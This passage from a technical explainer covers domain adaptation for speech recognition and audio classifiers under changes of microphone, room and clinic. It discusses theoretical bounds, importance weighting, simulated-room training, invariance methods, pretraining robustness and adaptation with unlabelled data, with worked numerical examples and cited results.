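- **Half the divergence** is 0.5. The rules "always healthy" and "patient if device A" disagree on every recording from device A, which is half of the recordings in the first clinic and all of them in the second.
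- **λ** is 0.40. The best shared rule labels device B recordings healthy and follows the cough on device A. It is wrong for 15% of people in the first clinic and 25% in the second.

The sum is 0.95, so the bound guarantees only that the model is wrong for at most 95% of people in the second clinic, where its actual error is 50%.

Qualitatively, the bound predicts that a model should transfer well if it has a low source error, models of its kind can't easily separate source inputs from target inputs, and some single model works in both domains. Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training another classifier to distinguish source recordings from target recordings. The divergence is close to zero if this classifier does no better than chance, but if it separates the recordings perfectly, half the divergence is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100% or more.

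That makes the bound nearly useless for a new microphone. A classifier could probably use the constant offset to easily tell Shure microphone recordings from Nexus 6 phone recordings, but in the replay experiment by Mathur and colleagues, the mismatch between those two devices added only about half a percentage point to the word error rate. The divergence measures the worst disagreement between any two possible models, while the loss depends on the one model in use.

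The term λ can also be large on its own. *A Study of Enhancement, Augmentation, and Autoencoder Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tang, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) used meetings recorded simultaneously by headsets and a distant microphone. A recogniser trained on the headset recordings had a WER of 27.4% on headset speech and 70.3% on distant speech. One trained on both had 27.2% and 45.3%, a total of 72.5%. If no recogniser of that design could do much better, λ would be about 0.73, and adding the source error of 0.27 would bring the bound to about 1, even without the divergence term. The theorem doesn't cover transcripts, so this is only an analogy, but the same problem arises wherever the target task is hard for every model.

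In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) list 25 published bounds of this type and report that none of the original papers computed the full value of its bound. They adapted four bounds to neural networks and calculated them on two image tasks chosen to suit the theory, handwritten digits and X-rays. All four exceeded 100% error. Much of the excess came from the allowance for a limited number of training examples, which is very large for networks with many weights. Some of the bounds became tight when they used part of the training data to choose a starting point and allowed only for how far the weights moved after that. The calculation still relied on assumptions about the target domain that no one can check without labels.

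### Reweighting the training data

Under covariate shift, a developer can in principle correct for the change in inputs exactly. Write p_S(x) and p_T(x) for how often an input x occurs in the source and target domains. The expected loss in the target domain is the sum, over all inputs and labels, of p_T(x) · P(y|x) · l(f(x), y). Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) gives

target loss = Σ p_S(x) · P(y|x) · [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · l(f(x), y)

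The right-hand side is an average over the source domain, with each example's loss multiplied by the weight p_T(x)/p_S(x). This method, called importance weighting, needs labels only from the source. The same kind of classifier that separates source from target recordings can estimate the weights. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a recording a probability q of coming from the target, the estimated weight is q/(1 − q).

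Suppose 90% of a recogniser's training recordings are quiet and 10% are noisy, but half will be noisy in use. Dividing each condition's share in use by its share in training gives a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for quiet recordings and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for noisy ones. If the error rate is 5% on quiet recordings and 30% on noisy ones, the unweighted average on the training data is 7.5%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 30%, or about 17.5%, which is the correct error rate for the new conditions.

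If the source has no noisy recordings, the weight for noise is 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined. The weighted average then includes only the quiet half of the target domain, so it comes to 2.5% instead of 17.5%, and unlabelled recordings cannot supply the missing part. Very rare inputs cause nearly the same problem. If one training recording in a thousand were noisy, each noisy one would have a weight of 500, and a handful of recordings would determine half of the result.

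*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) therefore assumes that the target domain lies mostly inside the source domain. A change from quiet to noisy rooms may meet this assumption if the training data are varied. A new device usually doesn't, because its frequency response affects every recording, so no target input has a close match in the source unless the developer first removes the offset.

Weighting doesn't remove the shortcut in the clinic example either. It gives recordings from device B a weight of zero, since the second clinic has none, leaving only those from device A. Most of these come from patients, even when the cough sounds healthy, so the reweighted model still labels everyone a patient. The covariate shift assumption fails here because a recording from device A comes from a patient 95% of the time in the first clinic and 50% in the second.

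Importance weights may also have little effect on neural networks. In a small project on image classification, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that using them made little difference to accuracy under covariate shift. A likely reason is that a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, and a loss near zero stays near zero whatever its weight. The weights had more effect when training also penalised large parameter values, which makes a perfect fit harder.

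### What no method can guarantee

A better algorithm can't remove these difficulties entirely. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered any method that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They examined three assumptions: the source and target inputs are similar, a single model has a low error in both domains, and covariate shift holds. They proved that if either of the first two assumptions fails, success is not guaranteed, even when the other two hold.

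A model can fail in the target domain even when covariate shift holds and the two domains have similar inputs. Suppose each input is a whole number, the source domain contains only even numbers, all labelled "patient", and the target domain contains only odd numbers. The possible models are thresholds, such as "patient if the number is below 50". Because even and odd numbers alternate, the divergence between the domains is tiny for such models. Covariate shift also holds, because no number has different labels in the two domains. But the available data would be the same whether the odd numbers were all patients or all healthy, so a method that labels every odd number correctly in one case would label every one incorrectly in the other.

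Without similar inputs, the source data don't determine the right labels, as in the earlier example of a microphone that adds a new hum. One model may be right in both domains, but the unlabelled recordings don't identify it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains these results by noting that making the inputs look alike cannot create labels that the source lacks. Reweighting doesn't solve this problem either. Ben David and colleagues show that it can greatly help one task and greatly harm another, even when the available data are identical for both.

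A method may need a lot of data even under strong assumptions. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled recordings from the target domain, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

These theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every task that fits the assumptions, including contrived ones like the odd and even numbers, so they don't show that adaptation usually fails. They also assume that the developer has no labelled target data, and a few labelled odd numbers would be enough to solve that example. Engineers often know something about the physics too, for instance that a microphone adds a fixed offset and leaves the words unchanged. The theorems show only that a developer with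 neither labels from the new device nor reliable knowledge of how it alters the signal can't be certain that an adapted model works. They therefore don't support DARPA's claim about the cost of adaptation.

Recent research on testable learning with distribution shift, which *From Approximation to Emergence* also describes, accepts this limit. It requires a method to either produce a model with low error or reject the target data.

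### How well theory predicts measured losses

Recent work uses the classic bound more as a way to think about the problem than as a way to predict error. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), on adapting models to a particular robot, calls it a "structural analogy". Calculations of newer bounds have had mixed results. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) derives a bound for a family of forecasting networks and compares it with the measured rise in loss. The bound stayed above the measured rise in every test and was closest to it for a fixed shift. An older type of bound became infinite once the shift passed a certain size, so it gave no information about larger shifts, where a developer would most want a warning.

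A tighter approach estimates the worst plausible error for one model. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) builds on a method that trains a second network, called a critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. If the critic still disagrees with the model on few target inputs, the model's error in the target domain is probably low. *ODD* stops rewarding disagreement on target inputs that resemble the source, where the model should already be reliable. Mishra and Liu report that this gives tighter estimates on real data sets while rarely understating the error. The method assumes that the critic disagrees with the model at least as much as the true labels do. It also assumes that the correct labelling rule is the same in both domains, which is not the case with a shortcut like the clinic's.

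Other methods predict accuracy from unlabelled target data without a guarantee, for example from how confident a model is or how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of them on 29 shifted data sets. Most did well on distortions added by software but generally failed on natural shifts. A new camera or clinic is closer to a natural shift, so a method that works on artificial blur may overestimate a model's accuracy on real equipment.

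Ranking shifts by severity may be easier than predicting how much each one will reduce accuracy. *TabMF* (2026) measures the distance between data sets in the internal values of a model for tabular data. Across nine tasks, the order of these distances closely matched that of the published accuracy losses, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Nine tasks are few, none involved sound or images, and a correct ranking doesn't show whether the worst shift lowers accuracy by two points or forty. To measure the loss, a developer still has to label some recordings from the new device and count the errors.

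## Training for conditions not yet met

Developers can't collect recordings from a phone that goes on sale next year, or from a stranger's kitchen. But they can train on so many different rooms, noises and microphones that a new one will probably resemble something in the training data. Engineers call this multi-condition training. For speech, software can produce most of the variety, because the equation y = h * s + n also describes how to turn a clean recording into a distant, noisy one.

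### From clean speech to distant speech

Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, give the procedure as an algorithm. For each clean recording, the software does the following:

1. Pick a room at random, then pick one of its impulse responses.
2. Convolve the speech with that response.
3. Decide at random whether to add noises that come from a single spot, such as a ringing phone. Convolve each one with another response from the same room and start it at a random moment.
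4. Draw an SNR of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 dB for each noise, scale the noise to match, and add it.
5. Decide at random whether to add background noise that arrives from all directions, again at a random SNR.
6. Store the result with the original transcript.

In step 4, the software multiplies each noise sample by √(P / (N · 10^(SNR/10))), where P is the power of the speech and N is the power of the noise. For speech with a power of 4, noise with a power of 1 and an SNR of 10 dB, the noise needs a power of 0.4, so the factor is √0.4, or about 0.63.

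Step 6 makes the method cheap because the words haven't changed, so nobody has to transcribe anything again. At 0 dB, though, the transcript may include words that no listener could make out, and training would then also reward guessing.

Ko and colleagues started with 300 hours of telephone conversations and tested on five hours of distant speech from ASpIRE, a US government competition on recognising speech in unfamiliar rooms. The table gives the word error rate (WER) in percent.

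| Training data | Distant speech | Telephone speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 56.3 | 15.4 |
| Simulated rooms only | 39.3 | 16.4 |
| Clean and simulated rooms | 40.4 | 14.9 |
| Clean and measured rooms | 38.6 | 14.9 |
| Clean and simulated rooms, with single-spot noises | 34.9 | 15.0 |
| Clean and measured rooms, with single-spot noises | 34.7 | 15.1 |

Training with simulated rooms and noises cut error by 21 points without any recordings from the test rooms. Leaving out the clean copies made results on telephone speech one point worse, while keeping them made results slightly better. The team halved the number of passes over the data when it doubled the hours, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

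Google used the same approach for its Google Home smart speaker because it couldn't collect enough matching speech before the launch. *Generation of large-scale simulated utterances in virtual rooms to train deep-neural networks* (Kim, Misra and colleagues, 2017) describes about three million virtual rooms with random dimensions, up to three noise sources, signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 30 dB and reverberation times up to 0.9 seconds. The software drew new conditions for all 22 million training utterances on every pass, so the model almost never trained on the same audio twice. The team deliberately kept these ranges wide and spent little effort tuning them.

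Google then rerecorded 15 hours of voice searches on three devices in a real room resembling a living room. On one device, the word error rate was 50.14% for a model trained without the simulator and 21.98% for one trained with it. On the original recordings, the two models scored 12.02% and 11.97%. Simulation therefore removed about three quarters of the 38 percentage points that the first model lost on that device, without reducing accuracy on the original recordings. Google knew in advance how far apart the smart speaker's two microphones would be and built that distance into the simulator, so the conditions weren't completely unknown. It also already had transcripts for all 18,000 hours of training speech, which few other developers could match.

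### How realistic the rooms need to be

Both teams simulated rooms with the image method, which treats each wall as a mirror. A reflection reaches the microphone as if it had travelled in a straight line from a mirror image of the talker behind the wall, and a sound that bounces twice seems to come from an image of an image. Each image adds one spike to the impulse response:

delay = d / c, height = r^g / d

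Here d is the distance from the image to the microphone, c is the speed of sound, g is the number of bounces and r is the share of the sound's amplitude that a wall reflects. If the talker is 2 metres away, the direct sound adds a spike of height 0.5 at about 6 milliseconds. If r is 0.8, an image 6.8 metres away with two bounces adds a spike of height 0.64 / 6.8, or about 0.09, at 20 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues added up roughly 4,900 of these spikes for each sound source.

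Rooms of this kind are empty boxes. In the simplest version, every wall absorbs the same share of the sound at every pitch, unlike any real combination of carpet, glass and plaster. The method also leaves out the scattering of sound from rough surfaces and its bending around furniture (diffraction).

In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, these simplifications hardly mattered. Measured rooms beat simulated ones by 1.8 points without added noise and by only 0.2 points with it. But the two sets differed in variety. The team had 325 measured responses and, in the set shown in the table, 20,000 simulated ones from 200 rooms. Measured rooms are scarce because measuring each one takes equipment and time. Szöke, Skácel and colleagues (2018), in *Building and Evaluation of a Real Room Impulse Response Dataset*, counted only 25 rooms in all the public collections for speech research.

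Bezzam, Scheibler and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on More Realistic Room Simulation for Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, compared measured and simulated room responses while holding variety constant. They took about a thousand responses measured in seven rooms and simulated each one with the same room dimensions and the same talker and microphone positions. They trained small models on each kind of response to detect the wake phrase "Hey Snips" and tested them on phrases replayed three metres from the microphone in an office. The table shows how many more wake phrases the models trained on simulated responses missed than those trained on measured ones, when both gave three false alarms a day.

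| Simulation method | One absorption value per room | With absorption by air added | With wall materials instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image method | 55.1% more | 16.7% more | 0.8% fewer |
| Ray tracing | 18.0% more | 14.6% more | 52.2% more |
| Both combined | 10.4% more | 5.0% more | 40.3% more |

Ray tracing follows many rays from the talker as they bounce and scatter. *Improving Reverberant Speech Training Using Diffuse Acoustic Simulation* (2019) proposed it as an alternative to the image method for training recognisers, using 5,000 room configurations.

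With only seven rooms, realism clearly mattered, since training on the simplest simulation led to 50% more missed phrases than training on the real responses. Variety can probably make up for some of the lack of realism. A model that trains on thousands of crude rooms must handle a wide range of echoes, and a real room may fall within that range even if no single simulated room is accurate. This explanation isn't certain, because the two experiments also differ in task and model size.

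The last column shows that adding detail can make results worse. Bezzam and colleagues looked up how much sound each wall absorbs from the name of its material. This made the image method perform as well as the measured responses but made ray tracing far worse. They suspect the scattering values, which the image method doesn't use. Nobody had measured scattering in those rooms, so the team used the share of the room covered by furniture instead. A more detailed simulator needs more facts about each room, and getting them wrong can hurt results more than using a simpler simulator.

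A few measured responses can still help. Szöke and colleagues found that a small number chosen to match the target environment worked about as well as a large number of simulated ones, and that combining the two worked best. Choosing them this way requires some idea of where the product will be used. They also cite earlier work in which variety between rooms helped more than variety within a room, so ten measurements in ten offices should be more useful than a hundred in one.

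### Where the 38% figure comes from

The most accurate simulators solve the equation that governs sound waves, so they reproduce diffraction and a room's low-frequency resonances. Solving it takes a lot of computation at high frequencies, so hybrid simulators do this only up to a certain frequency and use a geometric method, such as image sources or rays, above that.

Saini and colleagues write in their paper on FFASR that training on hybrid simulations has cut the median WER on measured rooms by up to 38%. The figure comes from *Improving multichannel speech enhancement through accurate room-acoustic simulations*, by Götz, Milo and colleagues (2026). They trained SpatialNet, a neural network that combines the signals of six microphones into a cleaner recording, and passed its output to a speech recogniser without retraining it.

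They trained one copy of SpatialNet on each of three sets of simulated rooms:

- **Random boxes** came from the image method, with dimensions and reverberation times drawn at random from wide ranges.
- **Matched boxes** also came from the image method, but copied the dimensions, positions and reverberation times of the hybrid rooms.
- **Hybrid rooms** were 324 furnished living rooms, classrooms and restaurants with realistic materials. The simulation also included the solid sphere on which the microphones sit.

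The test used speech convolved with measured responses, and in some conditions people talked over one another. The table gives the relative cut in median WER from using the hybrid rooms.

| Test condition | Compared with random boxes | Compared with matched boxes |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, short pauses | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| No overlap, long pauses | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| 40% overlap | 38.3% | 23.5% |
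| All conditions | 30.0% | 16.3% |

The 38% therefore applies only to heavily overlapping speech and to the weaker of the two comparisons. Over all conditions, the hybrid rooms lowered the median WER by 4.3 points compared with random boxes, but by only 1.9 points compared with matched boxes. More than half of the benefit came from choosing plausible sizes, positions and reverberation times, which the simple simulator can use just as well if they are supplied.

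The other 1.9 points cannot be credited to wave simulation alone either, because the furniture, materials and sphere changed at the same time. The wave calculation also stopped at 1 to 2 kHz, below most of the energy in consonants.

All the measured responses came from two rooms, one with changing furniture and one with adjustable acoustics. The team trained each copy only once, so the published confidence intervals cover variation in the test sentences but not in the random seed. All six authors work for Treble Technologies, whose simulator produced the hybrid rooms. Testing on measured responses was a sensible safeguard, because a simulated test could have favoured the company's own product.

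The same team found a similar benefit with a single microphone in *Training DeepFilterNet with Accurate Room Acoustic Simulations Improves Single-Channel Speech Enhancement* (Milo, Götz and colleagues, 2026). They trained a different noise-reduction network on hybrid rooms and on boxes with similar reverberation times. With the full speech set, the WER on its output was 12.7% after training on hybrid rooms and 14.5% after training on boxes. The WER was 16.7% without noise reduction and 2.2% on the clean originals. They say they can't attribute the gain to any one part of the simulation. Training four times as long improved the usual sound-quality scores but made the WER slightly worse.

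Better simulation probably helps, but for a developer who already chooses sensible room sizes and reverberation times, about 17% is a fairer estimate of the gain than 38%.

### Matching two versions of one recording

Multi-condition training gives a model many versions of the same speech with the same label, but the loss doesn't compare the versions with each other. Invariance training adds that comparison, which pushes the model to compute nearly the same internal values for two versions of one recording, so that their differences have little effect on later steps.

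Ewert and colleagues applied this to their voice-disorder classifiers. They convolve each clinical recording in a batch of 32 with the response of a phone, and pass the original and the phone version through the same network. A small extra network then turns each into 256 numbers. For every pair of positions i and j, the software calculates C(i,j), the correlation across the batch between number i from the originals and number j from the phone versions. The added loss is

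L = Σ (1 − C(i,i))² + 0.005 · Σ C(i,j)², where the second sum covers all i ≠ j

The first sum is zero when each number varies from recording to recording in exactly the same way in both versions. On its own, it would allow a poor solution in which all 256 numbers encode the same feature, such as the pitch of the voice. The second sum penalises that duplication. This design, known as Barlow Twins, comes from image recognition. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus 0.05 times L. The classifier needs no training data from the new phone, and once trained, it runs without the extra network.

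Without this training, the classifier built on Wav2Vec lost 12.5 points on the worst phone, the Moto G9. The classifier that improved most on that phone, by 9.1 points, was built on a different pretrained model, HuBERT, and had lost 11.7 points. Subtracting 9.1 from 12.5 would mix results from two models.

The 9.1 points also come from a run in which the Moto G9 was one of the five training phones. When the team trained on ten phones and left out every Motorola, the gain on the Moto G9 was 7.1 points with Wav2Vec and 6.8 with HuBERT. These are the relevant gains for conditions not yet met, and they still recover more than half of the loss. Training on three phones, all made by Xiaomi, gave a gain of 4.6 points with HuBERT. Averaged over all 20 phones, the gains were only 0.9 to 2.0 points, because most phones had lowered the classifiers' scores only slightly.

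Ewert and colleagues also tried ordinary multi-condition training on the same ten phones. It did about as well as Barlow Twins on those phones, but Barlow Twins recovered nearly twice as much of the loss on phones not used in training. The main limitation is that the experiment simulated every phone by convolution, so the classifiers were tested on the same kind of change they had learned to ignore. A real phone may also apply noise suppression and compression.

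Barlow Twins also did better than adversarial training, an older approach that trains a second network to identify the microphone from the model's internal values and trains the model to prevent this. Adversarial training compares groups of recordings instead of pairs, which is risky when the groups differ in more than their equipment. In the clinic example, 95% of the recordings from device A came from patients, so a model could make the two devices' recordings look alike only by hiding most of the evidence of disease. Pairs avoid this problem because both versions come from the same person.

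### Specialised methods on equal terms

Invariance methods have a weaker record in image recognition. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite that gives each method the same network and the same amount of tuning. Each data set contains several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, or wildlife cameras in different places. DomainBed trains a model on all the domains but one and tests it on the other. Ordinary training on the pooled images did about as well as the specialised methods, none of which beat it by more than about one percentage point on average.

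Much of the advantage reported in earlier papers disappeared once the ordinary method was tested under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also insisted that a method must include a way to choose its settings without data from the target domain, because a developer who picks the settings that work best on a new camera has already used data from that camera.

*WILDS* (2021), the benchmark collection that includes the hospital slides mentioned earlier, also found that specialised methods did not reliably help. Later work has mostly improved on ordinary training by other means. In *SWAD* (2021), Cha and colleagues averaged a network's weights over many points late in a single training run. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points over the best earlier results on five of DomainBed's data sets, without using information about which domain an image came from.

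The success of Barlow Twins on simulated phones is compatible with these results. Ewert and colleagues used convolution to make exact pairs, which specify what the model should ignore. By contrast, a photograph of one dog and a sketch of another differ in many ways at once, so the method has to work out which differences matter. Still, among the studies covered here, only the team that proposed the phone method has tested it, and only on one task. DomainBed's results are a reason to wait for an independent comparison.

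Varied training data has a better record than specialised loss functions. In the Zambian cough recordings, training on audio from three phones instead of one improved the average result on a professional recorder without any change to the method.

### What large-scale pretraining bought

Pretraining adds much more variety, with audio from hundreds of thousands of sources. To judge whether it makes a model robust, one has to distinguish between being more accurate everywhere and losing less accuracy when conditions change than other models that started out equally accurate.

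Taori and colleagues made this distinction for image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They plotted each model's accuracy on the standard test against its accuracy on shifted images and fitted a line to the ordinary models. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that line:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy the line predicts from the standard test

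A system's effective robustness is how much better it does in new conditions than ordinary systems that match it in the original ones. Suppose ordinary recognisers with a WER of 5% on close speech have 20% on distant speech, and those with 3% have 14%. A new system with 3% and 14% is better than the first group in both conditions but has no effective robustness, because it only equals the second. A system with 5% and 12% has eight points of effective robustness. Among 204 image models, Taori and colleagues found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

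Training on 680,000 hours of audio gave Whisper a similar benefit in speech recognition. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared Whisper with a version of Wav2Vec fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test set. On 13 other English test sets, the Wav2Vec model averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. That 16.5-point gap, despite equal accuracy on LibriSpeech, is a clear case of effective robustness.

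One of the 13 sets is a harder selection of LibriSpeech's own audiobook readings. Most of the others differ from audiobooks in accent, vocabulary or style as well as sound, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of acoustics. Two of the sets come close to isolating it, because they cover the same meetings through headsets and through a distant microphone. The Wav2Vec model's error rate rose from 37.0% on the headsets to 67.6% at a distance, and Whisper's rose from 16.9% to 36.4%. Whisper's increase was smaller in percentage points, 19.5 against 30.6, but its error rate more than doubled, while the Wav2Vec model's rose by about four fifths. Which model was more robust to the change of microphone therefore depends on whether one compares points or ratios, though Whisper's advantage across the whole range of tests is much clearer.

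The two models also differ in which test conditions count as a shift. The Wav2Vec model's source domain was LibriSpeech, but Whisper had no single source domain, and its training audio probably included recordings similar to those in most of the tests. Pretraining helps partly because it leaves fewer conditions that are new to the model.

In FFASR's 2026 results, the leading systems have nearly the same accuracy on close speech but differ widely in noisy rooms. Any line fitted to predict distant scores from close ones would predict almost the same distant score for all of them, so most of that spread is a difference in effective robustness. Each system lost at least 23 points in the noisiest condition, although some of that loss came from words that noise had made inaudible.

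More training data doesn't guarantee effective robustness, as the pathology models described earlier showed when the scanner changed. Large pretrained image models can also differ in effective robustness. OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g were equally accurate on the original images, but their accuracy differed by about five points on Baek and colleagues' screen photographs taken with auto exposure.

The systems that lost the least accuracy on FFASR were large speech language models, which attach an audio encoder to a text model, and well-trained transducers, whose decoders output text as they process the audio. The speech language models ran slower than real time on the benchmark's graphics processor, while the transducers were among the fastest systems. A transducer is therefore the more practical choice for live captions in a noisy room.

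## Adapting a model after the change

Once a new microphone or room is in use, a developer can measure it, record speech with it, or pay people to transcribe those recordings. Tang and colleagues compared several ways of using such data on their paired meeting recordings, made with headsets and a distant microphone. The table gives the WER in percent.

| Needed from the distant microphone | Method | Distant speech | Headset speech |
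|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Train on headsets only | 70.3 | 27.4 |
| Nothing | Add simulated reverberation from random rooms | 63.3 | 28.7 |
| Recordings | Align the features of the two microphones | 61.8 | 31.8 |
| Recordings paired with headset ones | Repair the signal before recognition | 54.2 | 27.8 |
| Recordings with transcripts | Train on both microphones | 45.3 | 27.2 |

Training with transcripts reduced the error rate by 25 percentage points. Training without transcripts achieved about a third of that reduction with unpaired recordings and nearly two thirds with paired ones. The recogniser dates from 2018 and had no large-scale pretraining, so current systems would start from a much lower error rate.

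### With only a measurement

A developer who still has the old training recordings can alter them to resemble the new conditions and retrain with the same transcripts. Anastasakos, Kubala and colleagues (1994) did this for telephone speech in *Adaptation to New Microphones Using Tied-Mixture Normalization*, a DARPA-supported study. Their recogniser, trained on 62 hours of speech from a head-mounted microphone, had a word error rate of 31.8% on speech from a telephone handset. They removed everything below 300 Hz and above 3,300 Hz from the training recordings, to imitate the telephone's narrow band, and retrained. The word error rate fell to 13.9%, although the training data still contained no telephone speech.

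This required knowing only the upper and lower limits of the telephone's frequency band. On the head-mounted microphone, the WER was 8.9% at full bandwidth and 11.0% within the telephone band. Missing frequencies, which retraining can't restore, therefore accounted for about two of the five percentage points that still separated the telephone from the head-mounted microphone. All the calls were local and used one type of handset, so a real telephone service would have been harder.

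For a room, the equivalent measurement is an impulse response. Fosburgh, Sharma and Naylor (2023), in *Room Adaptation of Training Data for Distant Speech Recognition*, played 25 recorded sentences through a loudspeaker at each of four positions in a small office and recorded them with a microphone on the wall. Software then estimated the response ĥ by trial and error. At each sample n, it used ĥ to predict the microphone signal y from the recent samples x of the original recording, and calculated the error

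e(n) = y(n) − ĥ · x(n)

It then adjusted ĥ slightly to reduce the error and repeated this up to 500,000 times. Finally, the team convolved several hundred hours of clean speech with the estimated responses and trained a recogniser on the result.

A recogniser trained on clean speech had a WER of 48.9% on other sentences played in the same office. Training with randomly chosen simulated rooms lowered this to 13.1%, with simulated rooms of similar acoustics to 11.6%, and with the estimated responses to 10.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on reverberant speech of any kind, and measuring the room removed about a fifth of the remaining errors.

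The extra gain also depended on where the team had measured, because each response holds for only one path through the room. When they left out each of the four positions in turn and tested there, the WER averaged 12.0%, so more than half of the advantage over random rooms disappeared. At one position, almost none of it remained.

In one older experiment, training on simulated distant speech worked almost as well as training on real recordings. *Database Adaptation for ASR in Cross-Environmental Conditions in the SPEECON Project* (Couvreur, Gedge and colleagues, 2003) tested recognition of Hebrew digits spoken two to three metres from the microphone. Accuracy was 58.7% after training on speech recorded close to the microphone, 85.1% after adding measured reverberation and noise to that speech, and 87.4% after training on real distant speech. Simulation therefore gave over nine tenths of the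 improvement that real distant speech gave, although a ten-word vocabulary is an easy test.

These methods can require as much computing as the original training, which fits DARPA's claim. But they need no new transcripts, so they contradict the claim if it is about the amount of labeled data.

### With unlabelled recordings

Even without transcripts, recordings from actual use contain information about who the users are and how they speak, which measurements of the room or microphone do not provide.

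In pseudo-labelling, an existing recogniser transcribes the new recordings, and a developer fine-tunes a model on the transcripts as if people had written them. This can work even when a model trains on its own transcripts. If most of the words are right, training strengthens the link between those words and how they sound on the new device. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many hours of audio, but the model learns any mistake that the recogniser makes every time.

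Rangappa, Carofilis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection for Domain Adaptation of ASR*, adapted two pretrained recognisers, Whisper Medium and the much smaller Zipformer, to call-centre conversations. They had 7,500 hours of calls without transcripts. To choose the best 100 hours, they transcribed all the calls with both models and a third, NVIDIA's Parakeet, and compared the three transcripts of each segment. They kept segments in which the transcripts differed by less than 5% of characters on average.

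| Pseudo-labelled training data | Whisper Medium, WER | Zipformer, WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| All 7,500 hours | 12.3% | 14.3% |
| 100 hours chosen at random | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| 100 hours on which three systems agreed | 12.2% | 13.3% |

Training on 100 filtered hours worked as well as training on all 7,500 for Whisper, and better for Zipformer. A random 100 hours gave Whisper more than half of the full gain. The filter saved training time, but three recognisers had to process the whole collection first. About 15% to 20% of the hours fell below the 5% limit, so a team that stopped after finding 100 such hours would need to process only about 500 to 670.

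Three systems can agree on a transcript and still be wrong, because they can all miss the same faint word. The filter also favours easy speech, so it may discard the noisy calls that a model has the most to learn from. The calls differ from the models' earlier training data in vocabulary and style as well as sound, so the results don't show how well pseudo-labelling corrects for a change of microphone alone. The team still needed about 22 hours of calls with human transcripts for development and testing.

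**Teacher-student training.** If the old and new microphones record the same speech at the same time, the better signal can provide labels for the worse one. The existing model, called the teacher, processes the close recording. A copy called the student processes the distant one, and training changes only the student, to minimise

loss = −Σ p_teacher(c | close, t) · log p_student(c | distant, t)

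The sum covers every moment t and every possible output c, such as a letter or a fragment of text. Suppose the teacher gives "light" a probability of 0.9 and "night" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards 0.9 and 0.1, and nobody has to transcribe the sentence.

The experiment by Tang and colleagues supports the idea that labels from the better signal are more useful. Their training procedure required a label for the speech sound in each frame, which software derived from the audio and the transcript. When the software used the headset audio instead of the distant audio, the WER on distant speech fell from 49.7% to 46.6%.

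Anastasakos and colleagues used paired recordings in a similar way long before neural recognisers became common. Their model represented speech sounds as clusters of features. They matched each frame of the old microphone's recording to its best cluster, then moved each cluster to the average of the corresponding frames from the new microphone. With 400 sentence pairs, this lowered the WER on a desk microphone from 10.6% to 9.6%, compared with 7.9% on the original microphone.

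Teacher-student training fails if the paired recordings are not aligned in time. A distant recording can lag the close one by a whole frame step unless software corrects for the delay. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. When no real pairs exist, a developer can simulate the distant recordings by convolving close ones with a measured room impulse response.

**Feature alignment** also uses unlabelled recordings, but to make the model's internal values for the new device follow the same distribution as those for the old one. The simplest version matches the averages. Stricter versions also match the spread, or train a second network to tell the devices apart, as in the adversarial method described earlier.

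Tang and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to divide each short stretch of speech into two sets of values. Those that stayed similar throughout an utterance should describe the speaker and microphone, and those that changed should describe the words. The researchers then trained a recogniser on the changing values, using only headset speech. This reduced errors on distant speech but increased them on headset speech (see the opening table), probably because the compression lost some information about the words. When they also gave the recogniser the autoencoder's uncertainty estimates, the WER on distant speech rose to 72.9%, worse than without adaptation.

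Differences in the amount of silence can distort alignment, just as they can distort cepstral mean normalisation. Suppose a feature is 10 for speech and 0 for silence. If the old recordings are 20% silence and the new ones 60%, the averages are 8 and 4. Matching them adds 4 to every new frame, so silence becomes 4 and speech becomes 14, even though the microphone hadn't altered either value.

### With only the incoming signal

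Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, with no data except the recording it has to transcribe. Since there is no right answer to compare with, most methods try to make the model more certain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, for which *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) gives the usual formula:

H(p) = −Σ p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the probability of output c. Suppose someone says "light" and the model gives "light" 0.6 and "night" 0.4. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.67. If adaptation changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.33. But if the model had started with 0.6 for "night", the same procedure would have made it 90% certain of the wrong word.

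The method can still help on average because the same weights affect every word. A change that raises the model's confidence in the clearer words may also compensate for the noise or the microphone, which can correct some of the unclear words.

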